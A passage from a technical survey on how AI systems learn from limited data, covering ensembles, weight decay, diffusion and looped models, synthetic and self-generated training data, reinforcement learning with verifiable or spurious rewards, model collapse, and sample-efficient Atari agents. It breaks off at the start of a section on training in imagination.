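The paper's largest factor, 17.5, comes from mathematics. The team further trained a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. However, the model trained on more text used another team's settings. On the 4 billion tokens, changing just one of those settings, the number of examples in each training step, raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Part of the factor may therefore come from better settings, which could have helped the model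 trained on 73 billion tokens too.

### Diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns by having a random share of a passage's tokens hidden and filling them in using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. It generates text by starting with a completely hidden passage and filling it in over several rounds.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens. Training hides different tokens each time a passage repeats, so the model gets a new exercise from the same text, much as an image model does when a photograph is cropped differently in every epoch. In 2025, Jinjie Ni's team and Mihir Prabhudesai's team each reported that diffusion models reach a lower validation loss than ordinary language models when both train on the same text many times. If so, a developer short of text would do better with a diffusion model.

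Xu and colleagues found that the ordinary models in these comparisons had too little weight decay. They trained both kinds of model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped the ordinary model much more than the diffusion model, and the diffusion model's lead disappeared. The results were also close with 140 million and 664 million parameters. The ordinary model's small lead in the last row doesn't show that it is better, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss.

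Hiding tokens still seemed to prevent some overfitting, so Xu's team added it to ordinary training. In their method, masked-input regularisation, the model predicts the next token twice for each passage, once from the original text *x* and once from a copy *x̃* with some tokens hidden. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next}}(x) + \lambda L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x})$$

where λ now sets how much the second exercise counts. The model works in the ordinary way once training is over, but each training step takes more computation because it processes every passage twice.

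Sometimes leaving out earlier words during training lowered the loss by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, with strong weight decay already in use. It helped most in predicting what follows unusual text, such as rare names or a mixture of alphabets. When earlier words are sometimes missing, the model can't rely as heavily on memorised details of them.

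Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text. The largest model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also rose from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would score 50 percent. Models trained on so little text are too weak for this test to measure their abilities well.

### A scaling law for limited text

To estimate the factor of 1.3, Xu's team needed a formula that fits repeated text better than the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and text, so it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, the loss fell more for larger models. This makes sense because a small model can't store everything in 100 million tokens, so extra text helps it little.

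The team's replacement, SoftQ, combines the two terms before raising them to a power:

$$L = E + (s + t)^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad s = A\,N^{-\rho}, \qquad t = B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}$$

The term *s* depends on the number of parameters, *N*, and the term *t* on the number of different tokens, *U*. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. If the model is small for the amount of text, *s* is much larger than *t*, and adding text changes little. If the text is scarce, *t* is much larger than *s*, and a larger model helps little. The constant ρ sets how abrupt the change is between these two cases.

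The team fitted each formula to results with up to 300 million tokens, then used it to predict the losses with 400 million tokens. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for Muennighoff's. SoftQ also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues best.

SoftQ is probably unreliable far outside this range. Its estimate of *E*, the loss that would remain with unlimited text and an infinitely large model, is only 0.306, compared with 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The two fits used different texts and divided them into tokens differently, but that can hardly explain the gap. A loss of 0.306 would also mean that ordinary writing is almost completely predictable.

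### The factor of 12.9

The largest reported data saving on a small pretraining set comes from the Slowrun benchmark, which the company Q Labs set up in 2026. Entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computing power, and the lowest validation loss wins. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a data-efficiency factor of 12.9 on this benchmark.

Their method, q0, builds an ensemble with less waste by taking many members from the same training run, instead of repeating the early stages of training for each one. Every two epochs, the program saves a copy of the model and then sharply raises the step size, which pushes the parameters towards a different solution. The step size falls over the next two epochs, and the model settles before the program saves the next copy.

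After the first few copies, each new copy is trained both to predict the next token and to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible token. Those probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone. For example, they might show that "sofa" would have been nearly as good as "couch". Leaving out the matching raised the final loss from 3.003 to 3.028.

Finally, the program sets how much each copy counts by testing combinations on about 132,000 tokens kept out of training. The copies with the lowest individual losses don't make the best combination. When limited to eight copies, the program chose only two of the eight with the lowest losses, plus six others that made different mistakes.

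The main version used two training runs of 128 epochs each, which together produced 128 saved copies of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A larger version used five runs with 960 epochs in total and produced 480 saved copies.

To calculate the data-efficiency factor, Slowrun compares a method's loss with results from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small, openly published program for training language models. Nanochat had a loss of 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion. The larger version of q0 had a loss of 2.987, which lies between them. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives

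$$1.2 + 0.2 \times \frac{3.0026 - 2.9870}{3.0026 - 2.9668} \approx 1.287 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Dividing by the 100 million tokens that q0 used gives 12.9.

Much of this factor does not come from q0's new ideas. Mandal and colleagues also report losses for simpler training, which the same calculation converts into factors.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Factor over nanochat |
|---|---|---|
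| Nanochat | 4.732 | 1 |
| One ordinary epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| Four ordinary epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models, 32 epochs each | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Training for four ordinary epochs is already equivalent to having 4 times as much text, and a plain ensemble is equivalent to having 10 times as much. Compared with that ensemble, q0 is equivalent to having only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much text. Its advantage is clearer in training time, because it matched the ensemble's result after about 56 epochs instead of 256.

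This is also why the factor of 12.9 can't be compared with Kim's 5.17. Kim's team tested their method against a baseline that already repeated its text and had a carefully chosen model size and number of epochs. Nanochat is a weaker baseline for such a small dataset, so the same method would get a larger factor against it.

Small differences in loss also change the factor a lot at this point in the curve. Nanochat's loss falls by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so an improvement of 0.016 raised q0's factor from 12 to 12.9. Factors based on test scores are even less stable. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the larger version of q0 scored half a percentage point lower than the main one, which is well within chance variation, yet its factor was 14.7 compared with 17.0 for the main version.

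The method needs less text because it processes the same text repeatedly. Over 960 epochs, the models process 96 billion tokens to match the result nanochat gets from a dataset of about 1.3 billion tokens. The main version's best result also requires running all 128 copies for every prediction. A developer could run just eight, with a somewhat higher loss, or could distil the whole group into one model, though Mandal and colleagues have not tried distillation.

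### Using the same layers more than once

A model can also do more computation on each token without more parameters. An ordinary language model passes each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped model passes it through some layers two or more times. The network in q0 runs ten of its 30 layers five times each.

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; Huazhong University of Science and Technology, ByteDance and the University of Toronto) tested looped models on far more text. In most looped models, the second loop starts from the result of the first. In the paper's main design, the second loop starts again from the original token but can look up what the first loop computed about earlier tokens. Only the first half of the network passes this information from one loop to the next, and the second half makes the prediction.

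With 700 million parameters, this model needed 232.8 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 400 billion, a 1.7-fold reduction in data. Adding the loops to an existing Qwen model and training it on another 100 billion tokens gave an average reduction of 1.4-fold.

In the team's tests on smaller models, two loops doubled the computation needed to train on the same amount of text. If the same holds for the 700-million-parameter model, it matched the ordinary one with 58 percent of the text and about 16 percent more computation. The ensembles need far more extra computation, but they also save more text. The finished model need not be slower to use, because it can loop over the user's prompt and then produce each new token in a single pass. A small version was as fast as an ordinary model.

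A developer could instead spend the extra computation on a larger model. Two loops through 700 million parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 1.4 billion. Zhu and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and it averaged 61.2 percent on ten tests, against 59.1 for the looped model. So looping seems to be a good way to save memory, but a larger model may make better use of the same text. This could change when text is so scarce that a larger model would overfit, which these experiments did not test. The team calls the choice between more loops and more parameters an open question for larger models.

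### From millions of tokens to trillions

Nobody has published a test of the largest savings on anything close to the amount of text in a leading model.

| Work | Most different tokens used in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues (q0) | 100 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 400 million |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.6 billion |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 178 billion |
| Zhu and colleagues (looped models) | 400 billion |
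| Llama 3, for comparison | about 15 trillion |

Kim and colleagues expect their factor to stay about the same with more text, because the curves for their different methods had nearly the same exponent (0.23 to 0.24) and nearly the same floor. But each curve was fitted to only four amounts of text, the largest eight times the smallest. Llama 3 was trained on more than 9,000 times as much text as the largest of these.

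Even if the factor holds, no developer could copy the method in full. Scaling Kim's five-model ensemble up to 15 trillion tokens in the same proportions would mean training five models with about 100 trillion parameters each. That would take roughly 8 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, about 15 times Epoch AI's forecast for the largest training run in 2028. A developer could use a smaller version, such as two or three models trained for a few epochs, but it would save less text.

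Strong weight decay takes no extra computation, but it may not help a leading model much. Kim's largest models had seven parameters for every token of text, so overfitting was their main problem. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had almost 1,900 tokens for every parameter, so it had little room to memorise its training text.

The savings from these methods can't simply be multiplied together, because the methods overlap. Diffusion models seemed to learn more from repeated text than ordinary models did, until the ordinary models were trained with enough weight decay, so diffusion and weight decay were mostly solving the same problem. Hidden tokens added a further saving on top of weight decay, but only by a factor of 1.3.

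For many languages, however, 100 million tokens is a realistic amount. Muennighoff and colleagues note that roughly this much text is left for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering a large web collection. A developer working on one of these languages could run most of these methods today, but they would probably start from a model pretrained on other languages, and the best combination of methods may then be different. When Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained Llama model on mathematics, repeating the text and averaging several models still helped, but stronger weight decay did not.

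## Can models produce their own training data?

Language models write far faster than people do, so a developer short of text could have one model write training data for another. Researchers call data synthetic if it comes from a model, a simulator or a rule instead of from people or recordings of the world. The value of synthetic data depends on where its information comes from. Suppose no document in a model's training data gives the opening hours of a certain bakery. The model can write a thousand pages about the bakery, but a second model trained on those pages could get the hours right only by luck.

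Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *D* the training data, and *S* the text that a model writes after training on *D* alone. Then

$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. Generated text can't contain more about the world than the data behind it.

Synthetic data can still help. It may come from a stronger model that trained on data the student never had. An outside check, such as a program that runs code and reports whether it works, also adds information. A model can also use computing power to work out what its data imply. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, point out that the usual argument against this assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The rules of Go, for example, determine the best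 move in every position, but someone who has only read the rules will play badly and can learn a lot from records of good games.

| Method | Where the new information comes from |
|---|---|
| A stronger model writes for a weaker one | The stronger model's own training data |
| A model rewords or connects existing documents | More computation on the same facts |
| A program generates abstract patterns | More computation, with no facts about the world |
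| A model attempts problems and a program checks the answers | The checks |

Training a model (the student) on text from a stronger model (the teacher) works well up to a point. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a teacher's text was up to seven times as effective as real text, but also evidence that the student's performance soon levels off near the teacher's. This method can't improve the strongest model, which has no stronger model to learn from.

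### Rewording existing text

In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in several styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Models trained on both the original and rewritten pages learned about three times as fast as those trained on the originals alone.

Rewording seems to do for text what cropping and recolouring do for photographs, because a model learns a fact better from varied sentences than from one sentence repeated. Moonshot AI tested this in 2025 while developing its Kimi K2 model. After ten passes through the same encyclopedia text, a model correctly answered 23.8 percent of a set of short factual questions, compared with 28.9 percent after one pass through ten different rewordings.

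In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find out how much reworded text to use. With plenty of data, models trained on one third reworded and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on reworded text alone was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on textbook-style passages that another model had written from scratch did worse on many kinds of writing. Rewriters with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better data, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the rewording rather than the rewriter's extra knowledge.

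### Writing one document from another

A rewriter from another developer may still pass on something from its own training data. Yang's team, from Apple and Stanford University, ruled this out by using only one fixed collection of text. They first trained an ordinary model on the collection. A search program then found pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and the computer code that implements it, and the team trained the model to write the second document of each pair given the first. They gave this "synthesiser" documents picked at random, collected what it wrote, and trained a new model on both the real and synthetic text.

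Ordinary pretraining treats every document as separate, so it misses what related documents have in common. To write a good partner for document *d*₁, the synthesiser has to work out the underlying idea, *c*, and write something new about it:

$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \sum_c P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)$$

For example, a model used one person's notes on San Diego coffee houses to write an essay on espresso machines and an article comparing the city's cafés with New York's.

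The table gives the average accuracy of models with 3 billion parameters on six sets of questions. All the models in a column trained on the same total number of tokens.

| Training text | 10 billion real tokens, 200 billion in total | 50 billion real tokens, 1 trillion in total |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated 20 times | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Real text, repeated less, plus synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
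| Far more real text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

In the smaller experiment, the synthetic text brought 42 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. In the larger one, it brought 48 percent, but the comparison was with only about 10 times as much real text, because the team had just 482 billion different tokens.

These percentages don't convert easily into a data-efficiency factor. If every doubling of real text raised accuracy by the same amount, 42 percent of the gain from 20 times as much text would correspond to a factor of about 3.5. The true factor is probably lower. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes through a text are almost as good as fresh text, so the first few doublings should bring most of the gain. The comparison also leaves out the computing power needed to train the synthesiser and generate up to 125 billion tokens.

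The synthesiser also generated made-up claims. An automatic fact check found errors in 15.1 percent of its documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. Models can evidently benefit from such text on average, but it would be a poor source for any particular fact.

### Abstract patterns before language

Besides facts, a model learns skills from text, including how to copy a name from earlier in a passage, keep track of open brackets and infer a rule from examples. A program can generate training data for these skills without using any text, much as TabPFN's developers generated artificial tables.

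Lee and colleagues generated training data with neural cellular automata. Each is a 12 by 12 grid of cells that start with random values from 0 to 9. A tiny neural network with random parameters is the rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its eight neighbours. Some rules freeze the grid, some turn it into noise, and the interesting ones produce structures that develop over many steps. The team discarded runs that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less. They cut each grid into 36 squares, turned each square into a token, and trained a language model to predict the next token. Because every run has a new rule, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

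The model then trained on text as usual. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, training on 164 million automaton tokens before 9 billion tokens of web text lowered perplexity from 14.66 to 13.82, an improvement of 5.7 percent. In other tests the data-efficiency factor was as high as 1.6. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of other text helped less than starting with the automata. The gains on reasoning tests were small. For example, the share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

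Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments and found a similar improvement of 5.4 percent. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which start out random. The team then made these starting numbers 50 times smaller. That alone improved the model trained without automata by 9.0 percent, and training on automata no longer made any difference. Lee's team had tried a control in which the starting parameters copied simple statistics of an automaton-trained model, and training on automata had still worked better. But according to Stern's team, earlier studies had all used the same scheme for the starting values and had therefore compared the automata with a weak baseline.

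Stern's team also tested whether training on the patterns is a good use of computing power. With only 100 million tokens of real text, using 1, 5 or 10 percent of a fixed amount of computing power on artificial patterns gave a higher loss than using all of it on further passes through the text. The patterns didn't help a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens either. They did help when the team added them to 50 or 100 million tokens of text without taking computing power away from the text, but this benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens. Once training on text began, the models quickly got worse at predicting the patterns. Mixing patterns in throughout training prevented this, but didn't clearly improve the results on text.

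Artificial patterns may therefore be useful mainly for languages with very little text, if the developer has computing power left after training on that text many times.

### One model sets exercises for another

A fixed source of patterns can't adjust to what a model has already learned. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues therefore trained two models together, both from random parameters, in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026). The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and each program produces a sequence of numbers from 0 to 255. The learner trains to predict the next number, and the generator gets a reward for useful sequences.

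The hard part was defining "useful". If the generator got rewards for sequences that are hard to predict, it could simply produce random noise, from which nobody can learn anything. The team used this reward instead:

$$r = \left|\nabla L(y)\cdot P\,\Delta\theta\right|$$

Here ∇*L*(*y*) gives the direction in which sequence *y* would push the learner's parameters, Δθ is their change since the halfway point of training so far, and *P* rescales each parameter by its usual step size. A sequence that the learner already predicts well barely pushes the parameters, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so both score low. Sequences that continue what the learner has recently been learning score high. By round 512, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic sequences. Random search would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find either.

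The learner never trained on real data, although the team used some text and DNA to choose the settings. Yet its loss on text, images, speech and music fell as a power of the computing power used, with exponents similar to those from training on real data. To explain this, Cowsik's team split the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{B}{D_c^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{D_u^{\gamma}}$$

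*D_c* is information about a particular world, such as names, dates and spellings. *D_u* is structure that turns up in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. Invented exercises can increase only *D_u*, so the loss levels off at a higher value than it would with real data. Models with similar exponents improve at similar rates, but they aren't necessarily equally good. Tel Aviv University also stressed this limit when it announced the work in November, and Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports that the method can't teach facts about the real world.

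All of the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Training on sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a similar but simpler method, which draws a new artificial language at random for every training sequence. Nobody has yet shown that either method reduces the amount of text a large language model needs, and the results of Stern's team are a reason for caution.

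### Many attempts and an automatic check

Developers turn a model's own attempts at mathematics problems and coding tasks into training data by using a program to check the answers or run the code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at each problem. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs problems and their answers, but no worked solutions.

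A common version of the method, GRPO, weights each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r_i* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* the average reward and *s* the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

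In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, without any worked solutions, had raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME contest from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The rules of a game or a simulator can provide rewards for an agent in the same way. Essays and legal advice have no such automatic check, so developers often pay experts to write or grade the answers.

### Training on a single problem

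Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the number of problems to one. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model for mathematics that solved 36.0 percent of MATH500. Training on one geometry problem raised this to 73.6 percent, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems. Training instead on a problem about the wind pressure on a sail raised it to 72.8 percent, even though that problem's official answer, 12.8, is inaccurate (the exact value rounds to 12.7).

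The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each training step, for well over 1,000 steps. That is more than a million attempts at one problem, and Wang's team says the method saves no computing power.

The model can't have learned much from the problem itself, because it could already do most of it. Part of the improvement came from formatting. At first, the model put its final answer in the required box in only 60 percent of its MATH500 solutions. When the team rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, the score rose to 65.4 percent. Format alone could account for about 29 of the 37 points gained with the sail problem. In a larger model of the same family, including the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised the score from 51.0 to 75.4 percent without any training. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2 percent.

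Other models gained less. Training on the sail problem alone raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8 to 45.8 percent, but training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2 percent. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, which again suggests that the training drew on skills the models already had.

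### Rewards for wrong answers

If the training mainly draws out existing skills, the rewards might not need to be correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 percent on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
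| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards given at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points must come from something already in the model. One candidate is its habit of writing solutions as computer code, even though it can't run the code. Before training, the model did this in 65 percent of its solutions, and those were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training raised the share with code to 90 percent or more, even when the rewards were random. But this can't be the full explanation, because if solutions of each kind had stayed as accurate as before, going from 65 to 90 percent would have added only about 8 points.

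Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* shows that this limit favours behaviour that was already likely.

Memorised test problems are another possible source of the gains. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen model could complete many MATH500 problems from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they also tried random and inverted rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards helped consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces some of the gains to particular layers that switch the network from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

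In Shao's other tests, correct rewards were clearly better than random or wrong ones on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models' training data. For Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards usually brought no improvement or made the results worse. A result from Qwen models alone is therefore weak evidence about how much data this kind of training needs.

Researchers still disagree about whether correct rewards can teach a model something new. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with such rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts, so training seemed only to make the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. In response, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks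 that same year, and it learned to solve some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The results may differ mostly because of the amount of training. Shao's team limited its conclusion to the computing budgets of openly published projects, which are far smaller than those of the leading companies.

Drawing out a skill the model already learned in pretraining is still valuable, because a developer can get the same result from a few problems and an answer key instead of paying for thousands of worked solutions.

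### Model collapse

Models can get worse when developers repeatedly train them on generated text without checking it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this deterioration model collapse.

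When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word accounts for 1 in 1,000 words in the original data, and each generation trains on 1,000 words from the previous model. The chance that the word is missing from the first sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If it is missing, a later model that learns only from such samples can't recover it. Feldman argued that rare cases make up a large share of what a program has to learn, so losing them matters.

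The same thing happens with measurements. If each generation fits a bell curve to *M* random numbers from the previous curve, using the standard maximum-likelihood formula, the expected variance after *n* generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n$$

With 100 numbers per generation, only about 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

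These examples assume that each generation throws away the earlier data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that developers have no reason to do so. They analysed linear regression, in which a program fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If synthetic data replaces the old data each time, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first model. If the developer keeps the real data and adds each new synthetic set to it, the error is at most

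$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times that of the first model, however many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved in much the same way, as did models that generate molecules and pictures of faces. Shumailov's team had also found that keeping just 10 percent of the original data made the decline much smaller.

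A dataset that only grows takes more and more computing power to train on. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise later in 2024, in which all the data remains available but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. The models got worse gradually, without the runaway decline seen when synthetic data replaces all the earlier data.

A developer who wants synthetic data to improve a model also needs more than to avoid a runaway decline. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved for simple models that if even a small fixed share of the data is synthetic and differs from real data, adding more of the same mixture eventually stops reducing the error. They also call this collapse, although the model never gets worse. In Kang's experiments, mixtures with reworded web pages showed no sign of collapse in a single round of training, while mixtures with textbook-style text written from scratch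 showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts.

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can keep improving on synthetic data if an imperfect but good enough check removes the bad examples. Developers can filter generated mathematics and code this way. They can do much less about the AI-written pages already on the web, because those pages carry no reliable label and no program can check whether they are true.

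## How much experience do game-playing agents, robots and self-driving cars need?

A program that plays games or moves a robot's arm can collect its own training data by acting and recording what happens. Nobody has to write or label this data, but every example takes time to produce, whereas web text already exists and developers can copy it in bulk. If a robot needs ten seconds to grasp an object, a million attempts take about 116 days nonstop. The robot also wears out and may break something, and somebody has to put the object back each time.

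Each trial also gives little feedback. A game of Go lasts a couple of hundred moves and ends in a win or a loss, which is at most one bit of information and doesn't identify the good moves. During training, a language model is given the correct answer for every token it predicts, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each answer can carry up to about 17 bits.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a program, called an agent, from such feedback. At each step *t*, the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward *r_t*, such as the points it has just scored. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the return:

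$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.997, a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Developers train language models on mathematics problems in a similar way, but those trials require only computing power.

A program can practise board games entirely on a computer, because the computer can apply the rules. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many. Nobody has a complete set of rules that a computer could use to simulate a robot working in a kitchen.

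### Two hours of Atari

Researchers use video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, to measure progress in reducing the experience agents need. DQN, an early DeepMind agent that learned from the picture on the screen, typically trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 926 hours of play. The Atari 100k test uses 26 games and allows an agent only 400,000 frames of each, or just under two hours of play. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame, so it makes 100,000 decisions per game.

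The usual score compares the agent with a person who has also had about two hours to get used to the game:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{person} - \text{random play}}$$

In Breakout, for example, random play earned 1.7 points and the person earned 30.5. EfficientZero, the agent Ye's team built, earned 414.1, so its gain over random play was about 1,430 percent of the person's.

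EfficientZero learns a model of each game as it plays. One network condenses the screen into a list of numbers, the state. A second predicts the next state and the reward for any action, a third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates the value of a state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. Before acting, the agent uses these networks to try out sequences of actions without touching the real game. It estimates the worth of a sequence of *k* actions as

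$$Q = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

where *r* now stands for predicted rewards and *v* for the predicted value of the final state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and three actions earn 0, 0 and 1 point and lead to a state with a value of 5. The sequence is then worth 0.81 + 0.73 × 5, or about 4.5. The search explores the most promising actions further, and the network that suggests actions trains to imitate the result. The next search therefore starts from better suggestions.

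An earlier DeepMind program, MuZero, already planned this way, but its median score on Atari 100k was only 23 percent. Ye's team made three changes that raised the median to 109 percent.

EfficientZero's most important change was to train its model to predict a next state that matches the one computed from the real next screen. MuZero's model learned mainly from rewards and values, which are single numbers and often zero. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so the model learns much more from each frame. Without this change, EfficientZero's median fell to 34 percent.

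The second change was to predict the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which a player will miss the ball, but easy to see that a player who stays still will miss it soon. Without this change, the median was 55 percent.

The third change corrected how EfficientZero uses old experience. An agent with only two hours of data has to learn from the same recordings many times, but the early ones show the results of its beginner's mistakes. EfficientZero therefore estimates the value of an old state by keeping only the first few recorded rewards, fewer for older recordings, and running a new search with its current networks to estimate the later rewards. Without this correction, the median was 84 percent.

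*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took the third idea further. For older recordings, its agent ignores the later recorded rewards altogether and averages the estimates from many imagined sequences. It still uses recorded rewards for fresh experience and early in training, when the model is too inaccurate to rely on. The agent can also control robot joints, which have endless possible movements, by searching over a small random sample of those movements.

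| Agent | Frames per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 220% | 96% |
| DreamerV3 | 400,000 | 112% | 49% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 400,000 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero roughly matched DQN with 1/500 of the data. Much of that difference arises because DQN is a weak baseline, since its designers weren't trying to save data. BBF's result suggests that planning is only one way to get these savings, because BBF uses a larger network and trains on its old experience more often, without planning in a learned model. *EfficientZero V2* reports that its agent's lead over others narrows as they all get more experience.

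### Games where two hours are not enough

The mean scores are misleading because a few games raise them a great deal. EfficientZero V2 scored about 1,380 percent in Breakout and 1,240 percent in Demon Attack, and these two games add about 100 percentage points to its mean over the 26 games. It beat the human player in 15 games and lost in the other 11, some of them badly.

| Game | Random play | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
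|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 25 | 100 | 69,571 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,974 | 42,055 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 1,197 | 7,388 |
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 29.6 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. An agent that tries actions at random almost never gets across, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. A person who sees the chicken and the road guesses the goal immediately. In Private Eye, a detective has to find clues and return stolen goods across many screens, also with few rewards. A learned model can't help much here, because it can predict only the kinds of events the agent has already encountered.

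One remedy for a lack of rewards is to add a "curiosity reward" for reaching unfamiliar states. This helped agents learn, but they still needed a lot of experience. Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020, used curiosity rewards and beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the full Atari set. The slowest, a skiing game, took it 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play.

### Training in imagination

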